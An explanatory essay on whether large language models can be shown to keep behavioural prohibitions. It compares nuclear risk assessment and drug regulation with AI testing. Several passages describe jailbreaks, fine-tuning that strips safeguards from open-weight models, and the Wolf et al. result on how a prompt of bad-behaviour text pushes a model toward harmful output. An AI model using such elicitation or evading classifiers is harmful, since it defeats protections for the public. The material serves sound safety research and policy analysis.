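# Can large language models be shown to obey behavioural prohibitions?

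## The claim that language models cannot be shown to obey prohibitions

A behavioural prohibition, often called a red line, is a rule that an AI system must never do a specified thing, whoever asks and whatever the input. Typical examples are helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into a computer, and copying itself without human permission. Proponents usually also require the developer to show with high confidence, before releasing a system, that it will keep the prohibition. This requirement is known as demonstrable compliance. The developer may rely on assumptions, provided that others can check them. Most of the disagreement is about this requirement. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help make nerve gas, but it is much less clear that anyone can show in advance that a given chatbot won't.

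Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, has pressed for behavioural prohibitions since 2023 and doubts that large language models can satisfy them. In September of that year he proposed that governments across the world ban a set of "unallowable behaviors" (Fortune, 2023). Shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, a group of Chinese and Western scientists called for red lines and wanted developers to demonstrate compliance to regulators' satisfaction (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). Russell said of developers who fail to do so that "they cannot build or deploy their systems" (quoted in *On the UK Summit*, a post on the forum LessWrong). His alternative, given in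 the full title of an interview after the summit, is to make safe AI instead of trying to make AI safe (London Futurists, *Don't try to make AI safe*).

### How a language model produces text, and what safety training changes

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next, given the words so far. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be parts of words.) *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, uses the example of "happy", after which "birthday" is much more likely than "under". A program picks a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers.

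Early models counted pairs of words, and their output barely resembled English. According to Russell, the 2023 version of ChatGPT used the preceding 3,000 words and computed its next-word probabilities with a circuit of 175 billion adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds in several hundred billion words of human writing, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to predict the next word better. Nobody writes in a rule about weapons at this stage. Newer models reason at length before they answer, but they also produce that reasoning from next-word probabilities.

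Safety training comes afterwards. In one phase, which Russell described for ChatGPT, paid participants hold conversations in which one plays the user and the other plays the machine, and the model trains on the transcripts. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, thousands of people rank alternative answers for accuracy, politeness and avoidance of improper topics. The developer turns the rankings into a score and adjusts the weights to raise it. Russell told the senators that without this phase ChatGPT would be prone to help with the development of bioweapons, among other things. The phase reduces such answers, "although not to zero", and much of his later argument depends on that qualification. Safety training makes a refusal more probable in the situations it covered, and possibly in similar ones, but it does not add a separate rule that the program has to check before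 it answers.

A jailbreak exploits this without changing the weights. It is an input, sometimes a long conversation, that gets a model or system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on new examples, which can undo the earlier training. A customer can do this where a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, and anyone with the hardware can do it to an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. One defence is a safety classifier, a separate model that checks what users send or what the main model produces and blocks whatever it classifies as prohibited. An attacker must then get the main model to produce the material and also get the material past the classifier.

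### Russell's argument

The argument begins with the burden of proof, which Russell places on the provider. In aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and sandwiches, he said, the provider must show that a product meets specified safety criteria before selling it, and "if that's not possible, so be it." He still held this view in September 2026, when he discussed proposals to slow AI development in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He wanted a barrier that developers could cross only by demonstrating the necessary safety properties, and said that slowing down was the wrong idea.

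A regulator then needs criteria more specific than "safe". Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that safety is easy to define for an aeroplane, which shouldn't touch the ground unless you want it to. A general-purpose AI system has countless uses and as many ways of doing harm, and he thinks it is hardly possible to write them all down. Red lines replace a full definition of safety with a short list of plainly unacceptable behaviours. He had conceded to the Senate that such requirements are necessary but not sufficient, so a system could obey every prohibition on the list and still do damage.

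Russell gave the Senate two reasons why developers cannot currently show that their models obey even the short list of prohibitions. First, the models are opaque, so engineers can inspect every weight and still not know why a model produced a given output. Second, models learn by imitating human writing, and human writers pursue goals such as persuading or selling, so a model may acquire goals of its own that nobody knows how to identify. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a later post on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly concludes that the developers of many current systems built on language models probably cannot prove compliance. It also cites opacity, and adds that if anyone could analyse such a system, the analysis would probably reveal that it violates the prohibition.

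These reasons differ in strength. Opacity prevents anyone from deriving a system's behaviour from its design, as an engineer derives the load that a bridge will bear, but opacity alone does not rule out showing compliance by experiment. The prediction that analysis would uncover violations is a conjecture about work that nobody has done. Russell had some supporting observations, including an exercise at MIT in which students obtained worrying guidance on pandemic pathogens from chatbots within an hour. But that exercise reflects how well safety training worked in the chatbots of 2023, which may change from one generation of models to the next.

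Much therefore depends on testing. Developers test prohibitions mainly by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* points out that researchers and policymakers do not always mean the same thing by the word. A single violation shows that a system does not always obey a prohibition, but a red team's failure to cause one shows only that it is difficult for those people, with those methods, in the time they had. Any confidence this gives is provisional, because a later team may try something else. Russell's own group provided an example from Go, in which programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player lost to an average player who adopted an unusual but legal style. The programs' apparent strength did not predict how they would fare against a style that their training had not prepared them for.

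Jailbreaks make this worse, because attackers don't sample inputs at random. *AI governance through global red lines* stresses that people find jailbreaks by intensive, directed search, and concludes that statistical error bounds are not enough and that the system has to behave robustly for "essentially all human inputs". Fine-tuning adds a different difficulty, because even if a developer has tested a model's weights thoroughly, anyone who downloads them can change them and run the untested version. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), Russell warned in November 2026 that users could strip the safeguards from freely available models and use them to create biological weapons.

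Russell concludes that developers have to build differently. He told the Senate that adding safety afterwards gives "highly porous" results. At a meeting in Dubai that October, he asked how governments could get companies to make systems "safe by design" instead of building them first and then trying and failing to make them safe (World Economic Forum, 2023). His candidates include systems that reason only by provably sound steps, and systems assembled from well-understood components whose properties combine predictably. He admitted that these approaches were less well developed than adding safety afterwards. Applied strictly in 2023, his rule would have taken language models off the market with nothing comparable ready to replace them. Russell accepts that consequence, but it would be his opponents' main objection.

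### Which prohibitions anyone can check

A developer can only demonstrate compliance with a rule that is clear enough to test. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, from a council whose members include Russell, gives the fullest treatment of this problem. It separates unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. Use restrictions limit what people may do with AI, as the EU's AI Act does for video surveillance, and the law normally enforces them with penalties after a violation. A behavioural prohibition applies to the system itself, even when breaking it would help someone with a legitimate purpose. An AI agent must not spy through webcams, for example, however useful the footage would be for its task. For behavioural prohibitions, the council also wants duties that apply before release, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent.

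Use restrictions and behavioural prohibitions can cover the same topic. *AI governance through global red lines* classes directing a system to imitate a particular person's voice as a forbidden use, and a system's claiming to be human as a forbidden behaviour. Only behavioural prohibitions raise Russell's question, because a use restriction can be effective even if the system would do anything its user asked.

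Ideally, the council holds, a red line has three properties:

- Clarity: the behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- Obvious unacceptability: a violation is a severe harm and clearly offends against social norms.
- Universality: the line holds across contexts, countries and times.

It adds that a useful line should be hard to comply with, requiring measures "well beyond simple output filters", because part of the aim is to push safety engineering forward. This intended difficulty is worth remembering when developers miss the standard.

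The council offers nine examples without endorsing any of them as law: self-replication, breaking into computer systems, advising on weapons of mass destruction, physically attacking people, impersonating a human, defaming real persons, unauthorised surveillance, disseminating private information, and discrimination. It acknowledges that several do not meet the criteria. Defamation law differs between countries, as do the groups that discrimination law protects. The ban on physical attacks may have an exception for regulated military use, which is hard to reconcile with universality.

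The prohibition "No breaking into computer systems" is comparatively clear. It forbids access without authorisation, and an owner can write down beforehand who may access what. A tester can place an AI system in a sealed network, mark some machines as off limits, set it a task and read the access logs afterwards. Some cases are harder, because companies hire specialists to attack their own networks, and an AI system doing that job has to recognise where its permission ends. Still, two competent testers reading the same log will mostly agree on what happened.

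For the prohibition "no advising on weapons of mass destruction", the council observes that what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A page on how a pathogen spreads may be coursework for one reader but give another the last information needed to build a weapon. A patient user can also split a forbidden question into parts that each look innocent. *AI governance through global red lines* proposes a tighter wording, under which the system must never give an unauthorised user detailed, actionable assistance associated with real bioweapons processes. Experts must still judge what is "detailed" and "actionable", and different panels may disagree. A reported violation rate for this prohibition therefore depends partly on who graded the responses.

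That post proposes drawing one boundary around what is definitely acceptable and another around what is definitely not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case until little ambiguity remains. Regulators and experts do this work, and the burden passes to the developer only after they finish. That order seems right, and it means that rule-makers are partly responsible for the present failure to demonstrate compliance on weapons advice.

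A prohibition may be hard to keep even when it is easy to check whether it was broken. An agent that runs software, for example, has many routes to a machine that it should leave alone, whereas a written answer about pathogens reaches the user through one channel, where a classifier can read it.

### What "compliance" can mean

Even when a rule is clear, people can mean quite different things when they say that a system complies with it. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the system violates the rule when given the input $x$, which may be a whole conversation.

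*Compliance without exception* means that $p(x) = 0$ for every possible $x$. Testing can refute it with a single counterexample but cannot establish it, because nobody can try every input. Establishing it requires something like formal proof. The World Economic Forum's council describes formal proof as the gold standard for software but acknowledges that other approaches are possible.

*Compliance at a stated rate* means that violations stay below some threshold $\varepsilon$. The developer has to say what the rate is a rate of. If $D$ describes the conversations that ordinary users have, the average violation rate is

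$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)]$$

and this can be tiny while $p(x)$ is close to 1 for particular inputs. Imagine that one conversation in a billion contains a jailbreak that always works, and that nothing else ever causes a violation. The average rate is one in a billion, yet anyone who knows the jailbreak succeeds every time. For a prohibition aimed at malicious users, then, a rate means little until the developer specifies the attacker: what skill, how many attempts, what access.

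Some researchers try to bound such rates. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* presents a method for computing high-confidence bounds on risk across large spaces of possible conversations, instead of counting successes on a fixed list of prompts. For the model DeepSeek-R1, the lower bound exceeded 70% in cybercrime scenarios under one of the study's distributions of conversations. A high lower bound shows that a model fails, but to show compliance a developer would need a low upper bound over conversations that resemble what a determined attacker would try.

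*Adequate measures* is a standard for the developer's conduct, such as running tests, hiring a red team and installing monitoring. A developer can meet it even if its system violates the prohibition every day. In July 2023 the leading AI companies made voluntary commitments that listed several unacceptable behaviours, and Russell complained to the Senate that they had promised only to give these "significant attention". One stricter version of the standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The developer must then connect its measures to a claim about the system, which critics can challenge.

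Russell moves between the first two meanings. He told Handelsblatt that rules are effective only if following them necessarily reduces risk to an acceptable level, and that for human extinction this level would presumably be zero. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that the following month he urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk" for each type of consequence, which suggests a permitted rate. His argument is almost impossible to rebut if compliance allows no exceptions, but that standard is stricter than the one nuclear regulators apply to reactors, which he uses as his model. The question worth testing is whether developers can show that violations stay below a stated rate when capable people are trying to cause them, though this is harder to settle.

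The claim that language models cannot be shown to obey prohibitions concerns the model itself, meaning the weights and the text they generate, but most people use a safeguarded system, in which the developer has surrounded the model with classifiers, monitoring and rules about accounts. Such a system can block the model's output even if a jailbreak works on the model. In *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, Amazon's Nova Premier showed consistently low risk, largely because built-in guardrails often blocked unsafe content. This result describes a guarded product and reveals little about how the model would behave without the guardrails.

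Some advocates of red lines would not count such protection as obedience. *AI governance through global red lines* calls for the system to be "intrinsically constrained by design", and the council's remark about output filters suggests a similar view. This seems too strict for a service that runs on the developer's own computers. If the system is prohibited from helping people build weapons, and no such help reaches anyone, the system has obeyed the prohibition, whichever component blocked the help. The developer still has to show that the blocking is reliable, which requires evidence about the whole system.

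An open-weight release includes only the model, not the classifiers and account rules on the developer's servers. Russell's remedy for that case is also outside the model. He suggested to the Senate that computer hardware could block any software lacking a proof of safety or an authorised signature. In the November 2026 interview that Daily Baltic summarised, he proposed building an unremovable security lock into chips during production.

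## How nuclear power and medicine prove that limits are kept

Russell argues from precedent. In an article written after the Bletchley summit, which the blog post *Red Lines* reproduces alongside another writer's objections, he observed that medicine and nuclear power do not consider "the difficulty of compliance to be a valid excuse for non-compliance". He wrote that nuclear operators must prove by fault-tree analysis that the expected time before core damage exceeds a stipulated minimum, while drug companies use error bounds from statistical sampling. Both proofs depend on assumptions that a regulator can question, such as whether results from adults carry over to children. *Red Lines* objects that fault trees suit only "simple physical cases". The two fields also demand less, in some respects, than Russell implies.

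### How engineers estimate the risk of core damage

Meltdowns are too rare for engineers to measure a particular plant's rate by waiting for them. Engineers model the accident as a combination of smaller failures, many of which happen often enough to count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this method probabilistic risk assessment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls it probabilistic safety assessment and gives detailed recommendations for it in *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024).

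The analysis starts from initiating events, which the IAEA defines as events that disturb normal operation and either damage the core directly or will do so unless something intervenes. One example is a break in a cooling-water pipe. Analysts compile a list of these events from operating experience at similar plants, earlier assessments and systematic reviews of how each component could fail. The list includes partial failures, such as one steam generator losing its water supply, because these can add substantially to the risk. Analysts then estimate how often each event will happen.

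For each initiating event, or group of similar ones, the analysts draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. An NRC training course, *Risk-Informed Regulation for Technical Staff*, traces one path in which a small coolant leak occurs, the reactor shuts down as it should, high-pressure water injection fails, operators lower the pressure, and low-pressure injection fails too. That path ends in core damage, but many others end with the plant in a safe state.

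A fault tree then traces the failure of one of these systems back to its possible causes. In the training course's example, water must flow from a tank through at least one of two pumps and at least one of three injection paths, so injection fails if the tank, both pumps or all three paths fail. Analysts continue down to individual valves, power supplies, maintenance outages and human mistakes, and assign a probability to each.

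Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives the core damage frequency:

$$\text{CDF} = \sum_i f_i \sum_{s \in S_i} P(s \mid i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the yearly frequency of initiating event $i$, $S_i$ is the set of paths from that event to core damage, and $P(s \mid i)$ is the probability of following path $s$ once the event has happened. NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes this as a Level 1 assessment. Level 2 estimates how often radioactivity escapes from the plant, and Level 3 estimates the resulting injuries and contamination. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Level 1 has relatively small uncertainties because engineers understand a reactor's protective systems well. Level 3 has the largest uncertainties because it depends on factors such as the wind.

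### Two pumps and a shared cause

A small example shows how much depends on one assumption. Suppose that an initiating event happens once in ten years, and that two pumps then have to start. Either pump alone would protect the core. Each fails once in 100 demands. If the pumps fail independently, the yearly frequency of core damage from this event is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000.

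Now suppose that a tenth of pump failures strike both pumps at once, perhaps because the same technician fitted the wrong seal to each. On any demand, the chance of such a shared failure is 0.001. The remaining failures are independent and have a probability of 0.009 for each pump. The frequency becomes

$$0.1 \times (0.001 + 0.009^2) \approx 0.000108$$

or about 1 in 9,000 a year. The pumps are no less reliable individually than before, but the plant is almost eleven times more dangerous. A third identical pump hardly helps. Under full independence it would bring the frequency down to 1 in 10 million, but if a tenth of failures disable all three, the answer stays near 1 in 10,000.

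Engineers call this common-cause failure, a type of dependent failure. The IAEA reports that past assessments often found dependent failures among the main contributors to core damage frequency. For example, two systems may share a power supply, a burst pipe may wreck the equipment meant to compensate for it, or an operator may repeat a mistake. The IAEA therefore wants analysts to model known dependencies explicitly and justify the common-cause probabilities they use. Russell gives the example of two tubes from the same manufacturer, whose independence a regulator might doubt. In March 2011, the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi disabled nearly all of the plant's emergency diesel generators together.

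A safeguarded chatbot has a similar structure. The model may refuse a prohibited request, and if it doesn't, a safety classifier may block the answer. If each misses one attack in 100, a developer can multiply the two figures to get a combined miss rate of one in 10,000 only if the failures are independent. There is reason to doubt that they are, because both components may be language models trained on much the same text, so a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other.

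### What the numerical goals require

The figures that people quote for reactors are less binding than they sound. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, traces them from the 1970s. The policy that the Commission adopted in 1986 sets two numerical objectives:

- The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person within a mile of the plant, should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
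- The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation, for people within ten miles, should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance for newer reactor types converts these into absolute limits of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per plant-year. The 1983 trial version of the policy included a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a large-scale core melt, but the final version did not. In 1990 the Commission called a core damage probability below that level a "very useful subsidiary benchmark", but decided that uncertainties were still too large to make numerical objectives licensing requirements. The IAEA cites objectives of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for existing plants and 1 in 100,000 for future ones, and notes that some states treat such values as targets and others as strict limits.

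Russell's description therefore fits some countries better than the United States. In *Affirmative safety*, a proposal to apply the nuclear approach to AI, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) also write that reactor designs "must show" a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 years. US operators, however, must comply with detailed rules on design, construction and operation, and the NRC presumes that compliance provides adequate protection. The rules require several barriers between the fuel and the public. The NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* lists the sealed metal tubes around the fuel, a steel vessel nine inches to a foot thick, and a containment building with walls up to several feet thick. Risk assessment supplements these requirements and helps find weaknesses in them.

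Regulators licensed nuclear plants before anyone could calculate how safe they were. Congress required "adequate protection" in 1954 without defining it, and according to NRC, there was no method for calculating the safety of light-water reactors, the common commercial type, until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Before then, regulators relied on conservative assumptions about hypothetical accidents, and nobody had quantified the risk that remained. They put the burden of proof on the operator, as Russell wants, but accepted an engineering argument where a numerical one was impossible. An AI developer might ask for the same latitude. To deserve it, the developer would need something comparable to a containment building, a barrier whose strength engineers can calculate even when they cannot predict every accident inside it.

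The assessments also have known gaps. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety listed variable data, imperfect understanding of physical processes and "inevitable incompleteness in analysis". The operating record is another reason for caution. By the end of 2011 commercial reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five cores had been severely damaged: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is about one in 3,000 reactor-years, or about three times the objective for existing plants. The comparison is crude, because it pools very different designs and counts three reactors hit by one tsunami as separate events, but it is still hard to argue that the industry as a whole has kept to the limit.

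A sound risk assessment shows that the estimated frequency of core damage is low, given the list of initiating events, the failure data and the modelled dependencies. It doesn't cover accidents that the analysts didn't think of, so the barriers remain compulsory.

### How a medicine gets approved

A drug company cannot build a fault tree for the human body. Pharmacologists still disagree about how lithium works, though psychiatrists have prescribed it for bipolar disorder for decades. Medical researchers instead count what happens to the people who take a drug.

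Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" of a drug's effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. After laboratory and animal tests, a company typically tries the drug on 20 to 100 people to learn which doses they tolerate, then on up to several hundred patients, and finally in larger trials that usually enrol between 300 and 3,000. The standard trial randomly assigns patients to receive either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment, and neither patients nor doctors know which is which. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so if the treated group does much better, the drug is the most likely explanation.

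By convention, a drug trial succeeds if a useless drug would produce a result at least that good no more than one time in 40. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally wanted two successful trials, although it can accept one with supporting evidence. A useless drug would pass both trials about one time in 1,600 if their errors are independent. As with the pumps, they may not be. If the company used the same misleading measure of recovery in both trials, the second adds much less evidence than it would if the errors were independent.

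The evidence on safety is usually weaker. For drugs taken long-term for non-life-threatening conditions, international guidelines recommend exposing about 1,500 people before approval, with 300 to 600 of them treated for six months and at least 100 for a year. A programme of this size will probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Even with 3,000 patients, there is a 74% chance that none will experience it, so the absence of cases can only establish an upper limit on the rate.

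Trials also miss harms for reasons other than rarity. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. These are common even without the drug, so no individual doctor could have spotted the increase. It took a long placebo-controlled trial to reveal it. Of 1,287 patients on the drug, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 of 1,299 on placebo, and the difference appeared only after about 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it. Another painkiller, bromfenac, failed because people did not use it as the label directed. The FDA approved it in 1997 for courses of up to ten days, and the manufacturer withdrew it the following year after cases of liver failure, almost all in patients who had taken it for longer.

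Regulators know about these blind spots, so they keep monitoring drugs after approval. Manufacturers must report serious unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days. The agency also searches insurance claims and medical records for patterns, and it can demand new trials, require stronger warnings or seek a drug's withdrawal.

Drug approval shows that the benefits probably outweigh the harms found so far, for people like those in the trials who take the drug as directed. It sets no general ceiling on harm, and the FDA approves cancer drugs that make most patients seriously ill for a time. This makes medicine a poor model for behavioural prohibitions, which forbid certain outcomes however useful the system is otherwise. But regulators accepted lithium without a settled account of how it works, so a language model need not be ruled out because its workings are poorly understood. Instead of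 a full explanation, regulators need a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the product.

### Opponents who look for the weak point

The main objection to the comparison with nuclear power and medicine is that conditions chosen by an opponent aren't a fair sample. A pump's failure rate doesn't depend on whether anyone wants it to fail, whereas a jailbreaker can repeat any input that works. A risk assessment also requires an estimate of how often the initiating event will occur, and operating data can't show how often people will invent new attacks.

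The nuclear risk figures that Russell holds up as a model for AI do not cover deliberate attacks. The IAEA places malicious acts outside the scope of its guide. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its trial safety goals in 1983, it excluded sabotage because, it said, there was "no basis for measuring risk" in such cases.

They are not the only rules, however. Both fields have separate regimes for deliberate attack, and these offer a better comparison.

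Security at American nuclear plants is based on the design basis threat, an official description of the attackers an operator must be able to defeat. The public version includes well-trained, armed groups working in several teams, an insider who helps them, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps details such as the size of the group secret. Operators must submit a security plan and undergo inspections. At least every three years, the NRC also supervises mock attacks in which a trained force with simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" equipment whose loss would damage the core. If the guards lose, the operator must correct the weakness and provide temporary protection until it is fixed.

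This is red-teaming, and a nuclear regulator accepts it as evidence. The exercise shows that these guards, with this plan, stopped an attack of a specified strength. Nobody calculates a yearly probability of successful sabotage. The operator's obligation is also limited, and the government is responsible for threats beyond it. An operator need not defend against an attack by an enemy state. In 2007 the Commission declined to add the deliberate crash of an airliner to the threat that operators must defend against, although it later required designers of new reactors to analyse such a crash.

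Medicine's counterpart is the abuse-deterrent opioid. Some people crush prescription painkillers to snort or inject them, so manufacturers have made tablets that resist tampering. FDA guidance from 2015 describes the evidence a company needs to claim this property on the label. Laboratory staff try to defeat the tablet by methods ranging from simple to sophisticated and record how much effort it takes. Other studies measure how fast the drug from a tampered tablet enters the blood. In a third kind, experienced recreational users rate how much they like the tampered product compared with an ordinary one, without knowing which they have taken. After the product goes on sale, the company studies whether abuse falls.

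In its guidance, FDA asks that abuse-deterrent drugs meaningfully deter abuse, even if they do not fully prevent it, and no tablet of this kind stops a person from swallowing too many. Users also find other ways to abuse a reformulated drug. Endo reformulated its opioid Opana ER in 2012 to make it harder to crush, but the next year FDA refused to let the company claim that the new version deterred abuse. Some users then switched from snorting the drug to injecting it, and investigators linked injection of the drug to an outbreak of HIV in Indiana in 2015. In 2017 FDA asked Endo to take the product off the market, the first time it had sought to remove an opioid because of the consequences of abuse.

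These regimes change what Russell's comparison supports. He grants that red-team testing may give some confidence that causing a violation is "difficult", but treats this as well short of what other fields demand. Fields that face opponents largely require that causing a violation be difficult. They also require that the operator or manufacturer supply the evidence, that somebody specify the opponent, and that monitoring continue afterwards. An AI regulator could adopt these requirements without demanding proof that no attack exists.

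Still, neither regime quite matches the problem of a chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon. A raid on a nuclear plant could be catastrophic, but the attackers get few attempts and may die in the first. People who tamper with opioids can experiment cheaply and share their methods, but each tablet harms one or a few people. With a chatbot, an attacker may be able to make thousands of cheap attempts at something that could kill a great many people. Regulators who accept a painkiller that is "difficult" to tamper with would have good reason to set a much higher bar for chatbots. Experiments will have to show how high a bar developers can meet.

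### Whether the tested product stays the same

Apart from the opponent, the comparison depends on how well anyone understands how the product works, whether it stays the same after the regulator approves it, and whether the buyer can alter it.

The clearest advantage reactors have over language models is that engineers understand how they work. An engineer can say why a pump matters, what stops it from working and how its failure spreads. Wasil and colleagues stress this kind of understanding. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who warned in discussing the Challenger disaster that surviving a poorly understood fault once does not guarantee surviving it again. They propose that regulators consider how a model behaves, what happens inside it and how the developer trained it. One test they suggest is whether developers can predict a model's behaviour in new situations. In 2024 they conceded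 that research into models' inner workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety.

Without such findings, the proposed numerical limits are hard to use. For example, one would require a developer to keep the risk of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons below 1 in 100,000. A nuclear analyst reaches a figure of that size by multiplying the failure rates of known parts. A language model has no comparable list of parts, so its developer would have to measure the risk directly, which takes a great many relevant tests, or argue for a figure by judgement, which is difficult for a regulator to check. This is a problem with the threshold more than with the demand for evidence, since a regulator could base the requirement on something testers can observe, such as how long a skilled team needs to defeat the safeguards.

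Pumps wear out and patients differ from one another, but a developer can run exactly the same language model weights for years. In practice, developers usually change the product by replacing models, rewriting the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, retraining classifiers or connecting new tools. After any of these changes, the earlier test results come from a slightly different system.

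Reactors change too, so the IAEA recommends fixing a "freeze date" to establish which version of the plant an assessment covers. Analysts then maintain a "living" assessment, updating it as the plant changes and new failure data arrive. A drug manufacturer likewise needs FDA approval before making a major change to a product's composition or manufacture. A similar rule could apply to language models. The work involved would depend on how much retesting each update required, and could be considerable for a developer that updates every few weeks.

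Exact copies of a model share every defect, whereas two pumps from the same factory may share only some. A jailbreak that works on one copy will therefore tend to work on every other copy under the same settings. In the terms of the pump example, the fraction of shared failures is close to 100%. However, the developer can also correct every copy on its own servers within hours, far faster than a drug company can recover tablets from patients' homes.

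AI releases differ in how much the buyer can alter the product. A utility cannot rebuild a reactor as it pleases, and even the changes that the NRC allows without prior approval must pass a test of how much they increase the risk. A patient can misuse a medicine, as the bromfenac case showed, but cannot easily turn it into a different drug. Similarly, the customer of a hosted chatbot can send it hostile inputs, but any fine-tuning takes place on the developer's service, where the developer can inspect the training examples and the result.

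An open-weight model has no close equivalent in either field. Nobody files an adverse-event report when a user runs an altered copy on a private computer. Once thousands of people have copied the model file, a regulator cannot recall it the way it can shut down a reactor or order a medicine out of pharmacies. To show that such a model complies, a developer would have to show that the prohibition survives any modification a capable user might make. The FDA requires something loosely similar of companies that claim an opioid deters abuse, but it only requires them to make the drug harder to modify.

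## What can be proved mathematically about a model's behaviour

An opponent can defeat evidence from samples by choosing conditions that nobody sampled. A mathematical proof would not have this weakness, because it covers every input in a stated set. Some researchers have tried to prove that language models cannot keep prohibitions, and others that certain systems can. Both sets of results depend heavily on their assumptions.

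The last step of a language model normally converts scores into probabilities with a formula that gives every token a probability above zero. The model therefore has some chance, perhaps one in $10^{300}$, of producing any given text, including a prohibited one, whatever the prompt. Unless the developer discards unlikely tokens or blocks some outputs, $p(x)$ is above zero for every $x$, and the bare model cannot be guaranteed to always comply. Odds of one in $10^{300}$ are not a practical concern unless an attacker can raise them.

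### How a prompt makes rare behaviour common

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that an attacker can, given certain assumptions. They write the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture of two components:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is the badly behaved component, $P_+$ is the well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $P_-$ before any prompt. The components might reflect different sources of training text, such as abusive forums and encyclopaedias. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small.

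A prompt then works like evidence about which component is writing. Let $w_n$ be the weight of the bad component after a prompt of $n$ sentences, $s_1$ to $s_n$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{w_n}{1-w_n} = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P_-(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}{P_+(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}$$

Each sentence that the bad component would be more likely to write adds to its log-odds. Suppose that the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, which gives log-odds of about −13.8, and that each sentence adds 1. Its weight reaches 55% after 14 sentences and 99.8% after 20. If better safety training had cut the initial weight a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker would have needed 21 sentences instead of 14 to push the weight above 50%.

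The theorem itself guarantees a prompt of length

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\eta} + \log 4\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a lower limit on the average shift per sentence and $\eta$ is how close the attacker wants to get to the bad component's behaviour, on a scale from −1 to +1. With $\beta = 1$, $\alpha$ at one in a million and $\eta = 0.1$, the formula gives 18 sentences. The proof finds the prompt by sampling sentences from $P_-$, so the attacker in effect shows the model a passage of bad behaviour and lets it continue.

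Wolf and colleagues also analyse some common countermeasures, all of which make an attack harder without preventing it. Standing instructions to behave well force the attacker to write more, roughly in proportion to the length of the instructions. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and count as evidence for the good component. If the developer generates $n$ answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the required prompt grows by $(\log n)/\beta$, which for 1,000 answers means another seven sentences in the example.

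Any distribution can be split in two, so the equation for the mixture assumes very little, but the theorem needs much stronger assumptions about the parts. The bad component must remain distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt is, and it must keep behaving badly after every prompt. A model that reliably refused whenever its prompt contained bad behaviour would break the second assumption. The theorem concerns the average score of single sentences on a trait such as politeness, so it does not guarantee that a model will produce correct instructions for a weapon, which requires knowledge the model may lack.

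The researchers tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained open-weight model from Meta. Nobody can extract the true components of a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it in place of $P_-$. When they prompted the original model with text from this copy, the original's behaviour moved towards the copy's, with a fitted break-even point of about three sentences. Across their experiments, they estimated $\alpha$ at between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, but each sentence shifted the log-odds by 5 to 20. The shift was about five times smaller in the model before safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to elicit. The evidence covers one family of models and two traits, agreeableness and hostility to immigration, so it makes the mechanism plausible but does not establish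 it for weapons advice.

### Codes that defeat a filter

All of this concerns the model on its own. A developer can add a safety classifier, and a separate group of theorems deals with what such filters can do.

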